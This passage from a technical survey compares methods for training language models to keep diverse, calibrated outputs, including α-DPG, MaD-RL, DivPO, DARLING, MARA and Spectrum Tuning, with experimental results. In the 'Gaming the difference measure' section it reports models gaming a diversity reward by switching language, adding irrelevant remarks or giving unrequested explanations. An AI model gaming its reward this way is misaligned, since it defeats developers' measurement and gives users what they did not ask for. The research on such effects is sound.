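Minimizing forward KL to the target requires averaging over samples from the target, which take a lot of computation to get. Khalifa and colleagues used distributional policy gradient (DPG), which samples from the model being trained instead. It multiplies each sample's contribution by an importance weight, $p(y\mid x)/\pi(y\mid x)$, to correct for how often the model produces that response. Each response's score is its weight minus one.

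Go and colleagues generalized the algorithm to any f-divergence, in a method called f-DPG. Kruszewski and colleagues use a family of f-divergences with a single parameter $\alpha$, and call their version α-DPG. Apart from a constant factor, its score is

$$\left(\frac{p(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right)^{1-\alpha}-1$$

The divergence is forward KL at $\alpha=0$ and approaches reverse KL as $\alpha$ approaches 1. The table shows the first term of the score for a problem with one common correct solution and one rare one.

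| | Common solution | Rare solution | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 68% |
| Target | 93.75% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Model in training | 80% | 1% | 19% |
| Weight at $\alpha=0$ | 1.17 | 6.25 | 0 |
| Weight at $\alpha=0.25$ | 1.13 | 3.95 | 0 |
| Weight at $\alpha=0.999$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

At $\alpha=0$, the rare solution gets more than five times the weight of the common one, because the model being trained produces it much less often than the target requires. At $\alpha=0.999$, all correct answers have almost the same weight, so the method is nearly the same as rewarding correctness alone.

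Low values of $\alpha$ penalize wrong answers less. Kruszewski and colleagues give an example with two equally likely correct answers and one wrong one. One model gives the wrong answer 34% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the correct answers. Another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, but gives one correct answer eight times as often as the other. The first model is closer to the target under forward KL, but the second is closer at $\alpha=0.5$. Reverse KL cannot rank them, because it is infinite for any model that sometimes gives an answer with zero target probability.

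Computing the weights also requires $Z$, which the algorithm can estimate from the same samples. In the Lean experiments described next, estimates from four responses per problem worked about as well as estimates from 128 responses by the starting model. A simpler method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, draws a fixed set of responses from the base model, keeps the correct ones and trains on them with the ordinary next-token loss. This also minimizes forward KL to the filtered target, but the model can overfit to the fixed set, and on hard problems the method discards most of its samples.

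### Coverage and accuracy on formal proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues tested α-DPG on problems in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs that a program can check. They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned to write Lean proofs, so the "base" in their target is not a base model in the usual sense. They trained on about 10,000 problems and tested on 200 others. The last column shows variety, measured as the entropy of the model's choice of earlier theorems to use in its proofs.

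| | pass@1 | pass@256 | Variety of theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 4.14 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% | 2.60 |
| GRPO, KL penalty of 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 3.94 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0$ | 61.8% | 88.0% | 3.90 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.25$ | 62.0% | 88.5% | 3.87 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.9$ | 67.0% | 86.0% | 3.47 |
| α-DPG, $\alpha=0.999$ | 71.7% | 81.5% | 2.54 |

The parameter $\alpha$ lets a developer trade accuracy against coverage fairly smoothly. With $\alpha=0.25$, the trained model failed to solve only three of the problems that the starting model could solve, given 256 attempts at each, and its single-attempt accuracy was still almost 7 points higher.

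The advantage over simpler methods is less certain. The gain in pass@256 over the starting model is four of the 200 test problems. GRPO with a strong KL penalty came within 1.5 points of the $\alpha=0.25$ model on both measures, so much of the improvement in coverage over plain GRPO may come from using any constraint that keeps the model close to the starting model. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from one task and one model.

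None of these models is close to the target either. The target is always correct on any problem that the starting model can solve, while the $\alpha=0.25$ model fails in 38% of its attempts. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity in ordinary reinforcement learning to the divergence it uses. But, as noted earlier, the divergence hardly affects the optimum of a sufficiently flexible model, so the differences must come from the course of training or from limits on what the model can represent. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest testing this by raising $\alpha$ gradually during training to see whether a model that starts with broad coverage keeps it.

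Training was unstable at low $\alpha$, so each score was capped at 10. Suppose the target gives a proof a probability of 50% and the model currently gives it 0.1%. At $\alpha=0$, the cap reduces the proof's score from 499 to 10. The cap therefore weakens the correction most for solutions that the model has almost stopped producing.

The experiments don't directly test whether correct proofs keep their original odds, which is what matters for a predictor. In the closest check, each model wrote 16 proofs for a single problem. The starting model assigned about the same probability to every model's proofs, even though the GRPO-trained model had written the same proof 16 times. A model can therefore write only proofs that are typical of the starting model and still have lost nearly all of its diversity.

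### FlowRL and DMPO

FlowRL and DMPO use targets that depend on the reward instead of on a filtered base model. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li et al., 2026) introduces DMPO and compares it with FlowRL. According to the paper, FlowRL learns a normalizing constant for a target proportional to $e^{r(y)/\alpha}$ and trains the model toward that target with reverse KL. Here $\alpha$ is a temperature, unrelated to the parameter in α-DPG.

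DMPO avoids the need for a global constant by defining the target only over the $G$ responses sampled for one prompt. The loss compares each response's target share, $p_i$, with the model's share, $q_i$:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}},\qquad q_i=\frac{e^{\phi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_j}},\qquad L=\frac{1}{G}\sum_i(p_i-q_i)^2$$

where $\phi_i$ is the response's average log-probability per token. DMPO adds this loss to GRPO's. Li and colleagues present it as an approximation to forward KL, but they use squared error because the gradient of forward KL can grow without limit when the model gives a response very little probability.

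Both methods were tested on hard optimization puzzles, such as finding a short route through many cities. The quality ratio compares a model's solution with a conventional solver's, and an invalid solution scores zero. The mathematics column shows the average over six benchmarks.

| | Visual puzzles, quality ratio | Mathematics, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.4% | 42.5% |
| FlowRL | 38.9% | 40.2% |
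| DMPO | 43.1% | 44.5% |

The figures for FlowRL come from a competing method's paper, so they may not show FlowRL at its best. DMPO's gains are encouraging for reasoning, but they are weak evidence that DMPO preserves a distribution, because the main results measure quality and the model's entropy during training was lower with DMPO than with GRPO. Li and colleagues interpret the lower entropy as confident execution of varied strategies.

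The DMPO target is also unsuitable for a predictor. If two responses have the same reward, their target shares are equal, even if the base model gave one a hundred times the probability of the other. Matching the target does not guarantee equal sampling probabilities, because $q_i$ uses the average log-probability per token. If two 400-token responses differ by 0.01 in this average, their shares $q_i$ differ by about 1%, but the model produces one about 55 times as often as the other.

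### Rewards for a target over categories

A developer can rarely specify a probability for every text, but can often specify one for each category, such as what share of responses should be in each language. *MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026), a method from Meta, derives rewards from four divergences to train a model toward these category probabilities.

Let $P(z)$ be the share of the model's responses in category $z$, $P^*(z)$ the target share, and $D$ the divergence between the two distributions. Making a response more likely raises the share of its category, which changes $D$ at the rate $\partial D/\partial P(z)$. To reduce $D$, the reward for a response in category $z$ should therefore be

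$$R(z)=-\frac{\partial D}{\partial P(z)}+\text{constant}$$

The constant does not affect the average gradient, because the shares always sum to one. Kulkarni and colleagues choose it so that every reward is zero at the target. The derivatives are then:

- For squared $L_2$ distance, $D=\tfrac12\sum_z(P(z)-P^*(z))^2$. The derivative is $P-P^*$, so the reward is $P^*-P$.
- For forward KL, the only part that depends on the model is $-\sum_z P^*(z)\log P(z)$. Its derivative is $-P^*/P$, which gives a reward of $P^*/P-1$.
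- For reverse KL, the derivative is $\log(P/P^*)+1$, which gives a reward of $\log(P^*/P)$.
- For JS divergence, the derivative is $\tfrac12\log(P/M)$, where $M$ is the midpoint of $P$ and $P^*$. The reward is $\tfrac12\log(M/P)$.

In training, the method estimates $P$ by counting categories in the group of responses to one prompt. Suppose the target share of a category is 25% and the group has 16 responses. The rewards for each response in that category are:

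| | If 1 of 16 is in the category | If 12 of 16 are |
|---|---|---|
| $L_2$ | 0.19 | −0.50 |
| Forward KL | 3.00 | −0.67 |
| Reverse KL | 1.39 | −1.10 |
| JS divergence | 0.46 | −0.20 |

Anschel and colleagues introduced GAPO in 2025 to encourage uniform coverage of valid answers. It is the $L_2$ case with a uniform target. When there are $K$ categories and all responses are valid, its reward is $1/K-P$ plus a constant shared by the whole group. As a category becomes rare, the $L_2$ reward rises only slightly compared with the forward KL reward.

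Kulkarni and colleagues combined these rewards with a reward for correctness and trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. The model could solve mathematics problems in any of five human languages and programming problems in any of five programming languages, with no language specified. They used two target distributions, one uniform over the five languages and one that gave three of them equal probability and the other two none. The model initially used English and Python almost exclusively, so they first fine-tuned it on correct solutions in all five languages of each kind.

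Reinforcement learning on correctness alone then moved the model mostly to Chinese on one mathematics dataset, to Spanish on the other, and back to Python for programming. With the added rewards, the median JS divergence from the uniform target was below 0.005 on GSM8K and below 0.008 on MATH for all four divergences. The three-language target was harder to match. The accuracy ranges below cover both targets and all four divergences.

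| | JS divergence, three-language target: reverse KL reward | JS divergence, three-language target: $L_2$ reward | pass@1 with matching | pass@1, correctness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.0064 | 0.0218 | 80.2–84.0% | 86.7% |
| MATH | 0.0065 | 0.0291 | 38.1–45.4% | 46.7% |
| CodeContests | 0.0059 | 0.0949 | 31.7–35.2% | 37.9% |

Training to match a distribution therefore gave accuracy about 1 to 9 points lower than training for correctness alone. Part of this difference comes from the targets, since the model is better at Python than at Go, and the three-language target excluded its strongest programming languages. Median accuracy ranged from 0.2 points below to 10.4 points above that of the model before reinforcement learning.

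The best divergence depended on the task. Reverse KL had the best median fit in five of the six combinations of dataset and target. Forward KL did best on a simpler task without a correctness reward, in which the model named one item from a set of five, such as the oceans. Changing the weight on correctness affected the fit about as much as changing the divergence did, so the evidence against $L_2$ is stronger than the evidence for any one of the other divergences.

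Results on the simpler task also show that the method depends on a known list of categories. When the prompt no longer listed the five valid answers, the average JS divergence from the uniform target on new topics rose from 0.065 to 0.173, and invalid answers became more than ten times as common.

### Stance-distribution matching

MaD-RL rewards correctness and proportions together, but it has no formula for the distribution that results. Dierking and colleagues derive one for their own method, stance-distribution matching (SDM), in which the categories are opinions. The developer specifies a distribution $q$ over stances, and the ideal objective is the usual RLHF objective with a limit on how far the model's stance distribution $p_\pi$ may be from $q$:

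$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p_\pi\,\|\,q)\le\varepsilon$$

They replace the limit with a penalty, whose weight is written $\gamma$ here. If $p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}$ is the stance distribution at the ordinary RLHF optimum, the new optimum is

$$p^*(s)\propto p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{1-w}\,q(s)^{w},\qquad w=\frac{\gamma}{\beta+\gamma}$$

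This is a geometric interpolation between the RLHF result and the target. If RLHF alone would split two stances 98/2 and the target is 50/50, the result is about 88/12 with $\gamma=\beta$ and about 60/40 with $\gamma=9\beta$. With $\gamma$ held fixed, every stance with a positive target share keeps some probability even as $\beta$ approaches zero.

Dierking and colleagues also prove that the penalty leaves the relative odds of responses within each stance the same as at the RLHF optimum. If RLHF would make the model express an opinion in only one wording, this method would too. The method therefore preserves a chosen balance of opinions without restoring the base model's variety of text.

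In practice, one language model judges which prompts are relevant to the chosen dimension, and another rates each response from 1 to 7. SDM compares the target with a running tally of ratings pooled over all relevant prompts. Each response to a relevant prompt gets an extra reward of $\gamma\log(q/p)$ for its rating, which is the reverse-KL reward derived above multiplied by $\gamma$.

The preliminary test used two runs starting from Llama3-8B-SFT. Each rewarded one side of one cultural dimension and set a stance target on a different dimension. In the first run, the probability of the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97%, while the KL divergence from the target on the other dimension fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second, the probability rose from 82% to 91% and the divergence fell from 1.12 to 0.67. The second run improved less partly because many questions involved both dimensions, so the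 reward pushed answers away from the target. These results show that training can make progress on both goals at once, but two runs without repeated seeds are weak evidence of how reliably it does so.

### Missing categories, judges and new context

All of these methods learn from the model's own samples, so they cannot directly reward something the model did not produce. If a category has fallen to 2% of responses, a group of 16 contains none of it 72% of the time. When every response in a group belongs to the same category, they all get the same distributional reward, which GRPO cancels by subtracting the group average. Some MaD-RL runs reduced a requested category to below 2% in this way. SDM also compares responses within a group, so its stance reward disappears whenever all eight responses get the same rating. A supervised stage that makes the model able to produce every category reduces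 the problem, but the MaD-RL runs that lost categories had already gone through one.

The labels can also be wrong. A program can check a Lean proof, and a language is usually easy to identify, but labeling a stance takes judgment. Suppose a judge labels a quarter of the responses that favor opinion B as favoring opinion A. A model that appears to match a 50/50 target would then favor A only a third of the time. Dierking and colleagues note that their results show movement toward the target only as measured by their chosen judge.

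A model can match a fixed target perfectly and still respond incorrectly to context. In the survey on religion, 30% of people answer "very", but 74% of weekly churchgoers do. If a developer applied the national target to every prompt, training would penalize the model for predicting churchgoers correctly. Dierking and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 and $\gamma$ to 1 in the formula for SDM. With those values, if the target applied to each prompt separately, context that tripled the reference model's odds between two stances would change the trained model's odds by only about 1%, unless the context also changed the reward or the target.

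Pooling the target over prompts, as SDM does in practice, removes this conflict, because a model could answer "very" 74% of the time for churchgoers and 16% for everyone else and still match the national 30%. But pooling does not reward that behavior either, because a model that gave one fixed answer to each question could match the pooled target just as well if its answers to different questions balanced out.

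The filtered-base target is better in this respect, because context shifts its odds between two correct answers exactly as it shifts the base model's odds. But this target requires a way to check whether an answer is correct, which a survey question does not have.

None of these experiments measured whether examples in a prompt still move the trained model's distribution by the right amount, and Dierking and colleagues say that SDM does not guarantee in-context steerability. MaD-RL allows a different target for every prompt, but its experiments used the same target throughout. To teach a model to respond to context with these methods, a developer would need known distributions for many different contexts.

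## Rewards that pay for diversity

GAPO and MaD-RL require the developer to list the categories of answer in advance, which nobody can do for short stories or gift ideas. Other methods don't need a list. They sample several responses to a prompt, estimate how much each one differs from the others, and combine that estimate with a quality score, so training favors responses that are both good and unusual.

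### Training on rare good responses

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, applied this idea to DPO by changing only the choice of training pairs. DPO usually contrasts the highest-scoring response to a prompt with the lowest-scoring one. Their method, DivPO, has four steps:

1. Sample a pool of responses to the prompt and score each with a reward model.
2. Put the responses near the top of the pool's range of scores in a "chosen" set and those near the bottom in a "rejected" set. A parameter $\rho$ sets how near: at 30%, each set covers 30% of the range.
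3. Take the most unusual response from the chosen set and the least unusual from the rejected set.
4. Train on this pair with the ordinary DPO loss.

A response can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if its words are rare in the pool, or if another language model classifies it as unusual.

In the first test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated a random person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Before DivPO training, it generated the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. A program checked only the format, so all valid outputs had the same score, and DivPO trained the model to produce rare valid outputs over common ones. Lanchantin and colleagues added some pairs of valid and invalid outputs to protect quality. They then drew 10,000 outputs from each model and divided the number of different values by the number of valid outputs.

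| | Different values, average of three attributes | Valid outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 100% |
| DPO, trained on fresh samples | 8.5% | 100% |
| DivPO, trained on fresh samples | 54.1% | 99.8% |

The paper describes the gain over DPO as 45.6%, but that figure is the difference in percentage points. DivPO produced more than six times as many different values as DPO.

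In the second test, the models listed five keywords for a story with a given title. With $\rho$ at 30%, DivPO's keywords were 74.6% more varied than DPO's, but their quality score was 6.4% lower. The untrained Llama model then turned the keywords into one-paragraph stories. On average, the 16 stories for a title contained 708 different words with DPO's keywords, 814 with DivPO's at $\rho=30\%$, and 921 with DivPO's at $\rho=50\%$. The quality scores were 0.164, 0.160 and 0.153, respectively.

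*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) keeps the existing preference pairs and changes their weights. It defines a story's deviation as how much it differs from all the other stories written for the same prompt. Rare but good stories then count for more in the training loss, as VentureBeat's *Midjourneys surprise new research on making LLMs write more creatively* explains. The paper applies this weighting to DPO and to ORPO, a similar method that needs no reference model. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports 23% more diversity with a 5% drop in a quality score based on Reddit. It also compares the trained Llama-3.1-8B, whose stories ranged from dark fantasy about bear princes to supernatural tales set underwater, with GPT-4o, which mostly wrote about nervous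 new rulers. Because these are different models, the comparison doesn't show how much the weighting contributed.

### Multiplying quality by difference

DARLING, from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, puts the diversity term in the reward of GRPO. For each pair of responses to a prompt, a trained classifier decides whether they mean the same thing. Let $d(y_i,y_j)$ be 1 if they differ and 0 if they don't. The reward for response $i$ in a group of $n$ is

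$$r_{\text{DARLING}}(y_i)=r(y_i)\times\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}d(y_i,y_j)$$

Suppose six of eight jokes about programming use the same pun and the other two are different. Each of the six has its reward multiplied by 2/7, and the other two keep their full rewards.

An idea that the model produces with probability $p$ has an average multiplier of $1-p$. Without a KL penalty, training therefore settles where $r\,(1-p)$ is the same for every idea that the model still produces. If there are only two ideas, with rewards of 1 and 0.8, training settles at 56% and 44%, whereas reward alone would push the first to 100%. Multiplying works as intended only when rewards are positive. If all eight jokes scored −2, the repeated pun would end up with the highest reward, so a developer whose reward model gives negative scores needs to shift them above zero first.

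Li and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 real user prompts. In the table below, the first two columns are win rates judged by GPT-4o, and the third is the number of distinct responses on NoveltyBench. DARLING also omits GRPO's step of dividing rewards by their standard deviation. The table shows the smaller model's results with and without that step.

| | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct responses |
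|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, starting model | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO, no division | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 4.34 |
| DARLING, with division | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |
| Llama 70B, starting model | 44.6% | 17.7% | 2.95 |
| GRPO, 70B | 73.3% | 89.7% | 2.31 |
| DARLING, 70B | 80.4% | 91.2% | 4.26 |

DARLING kept the smaller model's variety, increased the larger one's, and improved both models' win rates. Li and colleagues credit the higher quality to better exploration. For the 8B model, though, dropping the division accounts for more than half of the gain over GRPO on AlpacaEval and nearly all of it on creative writing. Without the diversity term, dropping the division does little for variety. On Arena-Hard's harder general prompts, DARLING won 31.1% of comparisons and GRPO won 33.9%, a gap that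 may be noise. Adding the diversity term to the reward instead of multiplying the reward by it gave similar results.

The evidence for exploration is better in mathematics, where Li and colleagues found that the division made little difference. A wrong answer gets a reward of zero, however unusual it is. On four sets of competition problems, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 26.9% in one attempt after DARLING and 23.4% after GRPO. With 128 attempts, it solved 61.0% after DARLING and 53.4% after GRPO.

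*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses determinantal point processes to score the variety of a whole group of responses. These processes use the determinant of a matrix of similarities between the responses. The determinant is close to zero if any two responses are near-duplicates.

### Gaming the difference measure

A model rewarded for diversity learns to produce whatever the measure counts as different. Li and colleagues replaced DARLING's classifier with the share of four-word sequences that appear in no other response. In mathematics, the model often switched to another language or added remarks about how hard the problem was, and its single-attempt accuracy fell to 22.5%, below GRPO's. In chat, this version gave only 3.59 distinct responses, though GPT-4o rated it about as highly as DARLING.

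A classifier of meaning is harder to game, but one of Li and colleagues' examples raises doubts. The prompt asks where to shop for a leather wallet and requests a single suggestion without the reasoning. Before DARLING training, the 70B model answered "Amazon" four times. Afterwards, it suggested Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, each time with several lines of explanation. Li and colleagues count the two Bellroy answers as meaningfully distinct because they give different reasons, though the user had asked for none. The classifier was also trained on the same human labels as the one in NoveltyBench, so the count of distinct responses is not a fully independent test.

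*Creative Priming* (2026) compared the writing style of a Qwen3-8B model before and after several kinds of diversity training. DARLING made responses longer, doubled the use of lists, and changed the frequencies of common function words more than the other methods did. The paper concludes that much of DARLING's measured difference is in style and not content. Its figures are good evidence that the style changed, but a count of function words can't show how much the content changed. Other diversity measures favor short responses, and *Diverse, not Short* addresses this bias by matching lengths when it selects training pairs.

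These measures may all miss some kinds of sameness. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that variety in stories' opening types and emotional arcs (how the mood rises and falls) still collapsed after training designed to preserve diversity. Two stories can have different characters, settings and vocabulary but the same plot shape, and a classifier that labels them different would reward the model for both.

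### Raising the reward of unlikely good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues, whose theory of collapse appeared earlier, avoid measuring difference at all. Their method, mode-anchored reward augmentation (MARA), uses the reference model's probabilities to adjust the reward. Let $\tau$ be the lowest reward that counts as good, and let the anchor $z$ be the good answer with the highest reference probability. The new reward is

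$$\bar r(y)=\begin{cases}r(y) & \text{if } r(y)<\tau\\ r(z)+\beta\,\log\dfrac{p(z)}{p(y)} & \text{if } r(y)\ge\tau\end{cases}$$

The optimum under a reverse-KL penalty is proportional to $p(y)\,e^{\bar r(y)/\beta}$. For every good answer, the $p(y)$ in the bonus cancels the $p(y)$ in front and leaves $p(z)\,e^{r(z)/\beta}$, so all good answers have the same probability at the optimum.

In the earlier problem, a common correct solution has a probability of 30%, a rare one has 2%, and wrong answers have 68%. With $\beta=0.1$, the rare solution gets a bonus of $0.1\times\log 15$, or about 0.27, which raises its reward to 1.27, while the common solution's reward is 1. At the optimum, each correct solution has a probability of almost exactly 50%, and wrong answers have about 0.005%. Without the bonus, the correct solutions would keep their original odds of 15 to 1.

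Nearly all ordinary runs collapsed on the task of producing 1 or 2 at random, but many runs with MARA came close to an even split and still learned the format. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on chat prompts. In that experiment, MARA modifies the reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO, and the quality scores come from a reward model not used in training.

| | Quality | Distinct responses out of 10 | Difference in meaning (embeddings) |
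|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for quality and 0.25 for distinct responses, so only the forward-KL version shows a gain in variety that is probably real. By the embedding measure, neither version produces more varied responses than ordinary training.

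MARA's target is uniform over strings, so, like the preference-matching objectives, it gives more probability to ideas that can be worded in many acceptable ways. The bonus also cancels the protection that a reverse-KL penalty gives against flaws in the reward model. GX-Chen and colleagues note that the bonus effectively relaxes the penalty for high-reward samples. A gibberish string that scores above $\tau$ by mistake would be as probable at the optimum as the best ordinary answer, although a real training run might never sample it.

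### Dividing reward by probability

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes inverse probability scaling, which divides the reward for an outcome by the probability that the model produces it. The paper traces collapse to the way training updates depend on frequency. When a model is trained to maximize average reward, the logit of outcome $i$ (its log-probability before normalization) rises at the rate

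$$p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 80% of the time, another 10%, and a wrong answer 10%. The average reward is 0.9, so both correct answers are 0.1 above average. But the first one's logit rises at a rate of 0.08 and the second's at 0.01, because the first appears in eight times as many samples. The gap between them widens even though they are equally good.

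Dividing each reward by $p_i$ cancels this effect, and the rate becomes

$$r_i-p_i\sum_k r_k$$

The first answer's logit now falls at a rate of 0.6 and the second's rises at 0.8. The probabilities stop changing when each equals $r_i/\sum_k r_k$, which here is 50% for each correct answer and zero for the wrong one.

The paper calls collapse inevitable under ordinary training, but its proof covers only training on reward alone. As wrong answers disappear, the remaining answers all score close to the average, and the drift toward collapse slows. A KL penalty also pulls equally rewarded answers back toward their relative odds under the reference model. The proof therefore explains how a model drifts during training better than it explains the optimum that developers usually aim for.

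The method estimates each outcome's probability from its share of the responses to one prompt. If 12 of 16 responses reach one correct outcome and 4 reach another, each of the 12 receives a reward of 1.33 and each of the 4 receives a reward of 4, so the rewards for each outcome total 16. A floor on the estimated probability keeps rare outcomes from dominating the update.

The HypoSpace benchmark uses puzzles with a known set of valid answers, so it can measure what share of them a model finds. Averaged over five random seeds, a language model trained with this method found 44% of the valid answers on causal puzzles (compared with 16% for GRPO), 90% on three-dimensional reconstruction (32% for GRPO) and 61% on Boolean logic (10% for GRPO). However, the causal result is the best of fifteen combinations of group size and floor, and with groups of four the method found only 18%.

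This paper and the MARA paper by GX-Chen and colleagues also test their methods on designing drug molecules with specialized language models. Both use REINVENT, a standard reinforcement learning method, as the baseline. On the easier of two tasks, MARA found 6,834 high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT. Inverse probability scaling found 7,371, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT. On the harder task, REINVENT found 5,433 molecules in the MARA paper but only about one in this paper. This paper's budget was half as large, but that can't explain the difference, because REINVENT needed only about 1,400 evaluations to find its first 100 molecules in the MARA paper. The set-ups must differ in some other way, and the gain from inverse probability scaling on the harder task may reflect a weak baseline.

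### Deciding what counts as good

DivPO's quality threshold depends on the range between the best and worst scores in the pool, so a single very bad response can change which others count as good. Suppose four stories score 0.16, 0.15, 0.14 and 0.13. With $\rho=30\%$, only the first is in the chosen set. If the pool also contains a failed response that scores 0, the range widens and all four stories qualify, so DivPO may train the model to prefer the worst of the four if it is the most unusual.

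MARA creates a sharp boundary at its reward threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, the anchor scores 0.9 and $\beta$ is 0.001. At the optimum, an answer that scores 0.81 is as probable as the anchor, while an equally familiar answer that scores 0.79 almost never appears. This suits mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is correct, but few reward models are accurate to 0.02. When the range of rewards is unknown, GX-Chen and colleagues set the threshold at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch, so some responses count as good even when the whole batch is poor.

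Inverse probability scaling needs no threshold, but its rewards must have a meaningful zero. If two answers have rewards of 1 and 0.5, their probabilities are 67% and 33%. Adding 10 to both rewards makes the probabilities 51% and 49%, although the preference between the answers has not changed. A Bradley–Terry reward model fixes only the differences between scores, so its scores would have to be rescaled first, and the choice of scale would determine the probabilities.

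### Variety without calibration

These methods improve one of the three predictor properties, coverage. Giving every good answer equal probability may suit a novelist who wants fifty ideas, but it is miscalibrated wherever the true frequencies are uneven. In the earlier example of weekly churchgoers, an even spread over the four survey answers has an expected loss of 1.39 nats, compared with 0.73 for the correct forecast. DivPO's invented people raise the same problem. Some names and cities are much more common than others in any real population, so a model that rarely repeats one is not predicting that population.

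Inverse probability scaling could produce a calibrated distribution if each answer's reward were its true frequency. But the developer would need to know those frequencies, as with the explicit targets described earlier.

These methods may make a model less responsive to context. At MARA's optimum, two good answers always have equal probability, so a description of the respondent that changes the reference model's odds has no effect unless it moves an answer across the threshold. DivPO's loss includes a reference model, which should preserve some of the description's effect. But the diversity term in all these methods compares responses to a single prompt, so it doesn't reward the model for answering differently when the prompt describes a different person.

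The main evaluations of DivPO, DARLING, MARA and inverse probability scaling do not test whether a language model's probabilities match observed frequencies, or whether examples in the prompt can still steer it. GX-Chen and colleagues' task of choosing 1 or 2 comes closest, but the correct answer is an even split, so a model that always spreads its probability evenly would also pass. Asking for a 1 with a probability of 70% would distinguish that model from one that follows the requested probabilities, and would take almost no extra work.

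## Supervised fitting to many distributions

The diversity rewards in the previous section improve coverage but not calibration or the response to context. A developer can train for all three with ordinary supervised learning if the data contains many samples from each of many distributions. Spectrum Tuning, which Sorensen and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, takes this approach. The method fine-tunes a base model on the training portion of Spectrum Suite, the benchmark they used to compare base and instruction-tuned models.

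### How Spectrum Tuning works

Each training text contains data from a single source, such as one person's survey answers, one viewer's film ratings, a list of baby names or repeated flips of a biased coin. Sorensen and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Start the text with a short description of the source.
2. Add examples from the source in random order, up to a limit of 1,024 tokens for the whole text. Each example has an output, such as a rating, and often an input, such as the film's title.
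3. Leave the description out of a random 20% of texts.
4. Compute the next-token loss only on the outputs and on the token that ends each output. Where the description is missing, skip the first output too, since the model has little to predict it from.
5. Train on every text once.

Training used about 38,800 texts in batches of 2,048, so each model received only about 19 updates. It took 16 to 30 hours on four GPUs. Ordinary SFT data has a single response to each prompt, so it gives a model much less evidence of how widely responses vary.

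### Why training on samples recovers the distribution

Training on samples from a source minimises forward KL to that source, as in rehearsal, so nobody needs to know the true probabilities. This assumes fresh samples. With repeated passes over the same texts, a model can also lower its loss by memorising the answers, which narrows its distribution around them. *Entropic Distribution Matching for Supervised Fine-tuning of LLMs* attributes both overfitting and limited variety to this loss, because it makes a model closely mimic its training data. In a single pass, the model has rarely seen an output before being scored on it, so memorising hardly helps.

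The model learns coverage from the first output in a text, because it has only the description and perhaps a question to go on. For the survey question on religion, the best forecast is the national distribution of 30%, 25%, 25% and 20%. A model that put nearly all its probability on "rather" would incur a large loss three times out of four. In another task, the model has to name a random country in Asia. Shuffling makes every country equally likely to come first, so training pushes the model towards equal probabilities, whereas a base model favours countries that appear often in its training text.

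Training on later outputs teaches the model to update its forecast using the earlier ones. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The best forecast for the first flip is 50% heads, and after three heads in a row it is 80%. A model that stayed at 50% would then have an expected loss of 0.69, and one that jumped to 99% would have 0.93, compared with 0.50 for the correct forecast. Training therefore penalises both ignoring the examples and overreacting to them. In his dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), Sorensen gives the example of a rater who calls a playful message full of strong language "very polite". When the next message also contains strong language, the model should expect a higher politeness rating from this person than from most people.

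### Results on new sources

Sorensen and colleagues tuned Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, then tested them on data sources outside the training set. The table shows results averaged over tasks and models. Losses are relative to the Spectrum-tuned model, and the last three rows give the number of distinct valid outputs in 100 samples.

| | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
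| Multiple-choice loss | 1.19 | 2.62 | 1.00 |
| Free-text loss | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| JS divergence from target | 0.083 | 0.228 | 0.069 |
| Yield, description only | 5.8 | 11.7 | 36.7 |
| Yield, three examples only | 37.2 | 21.5 | 42.1 |
| Yield, both | 44.2 | 20.7 | 49.2 |

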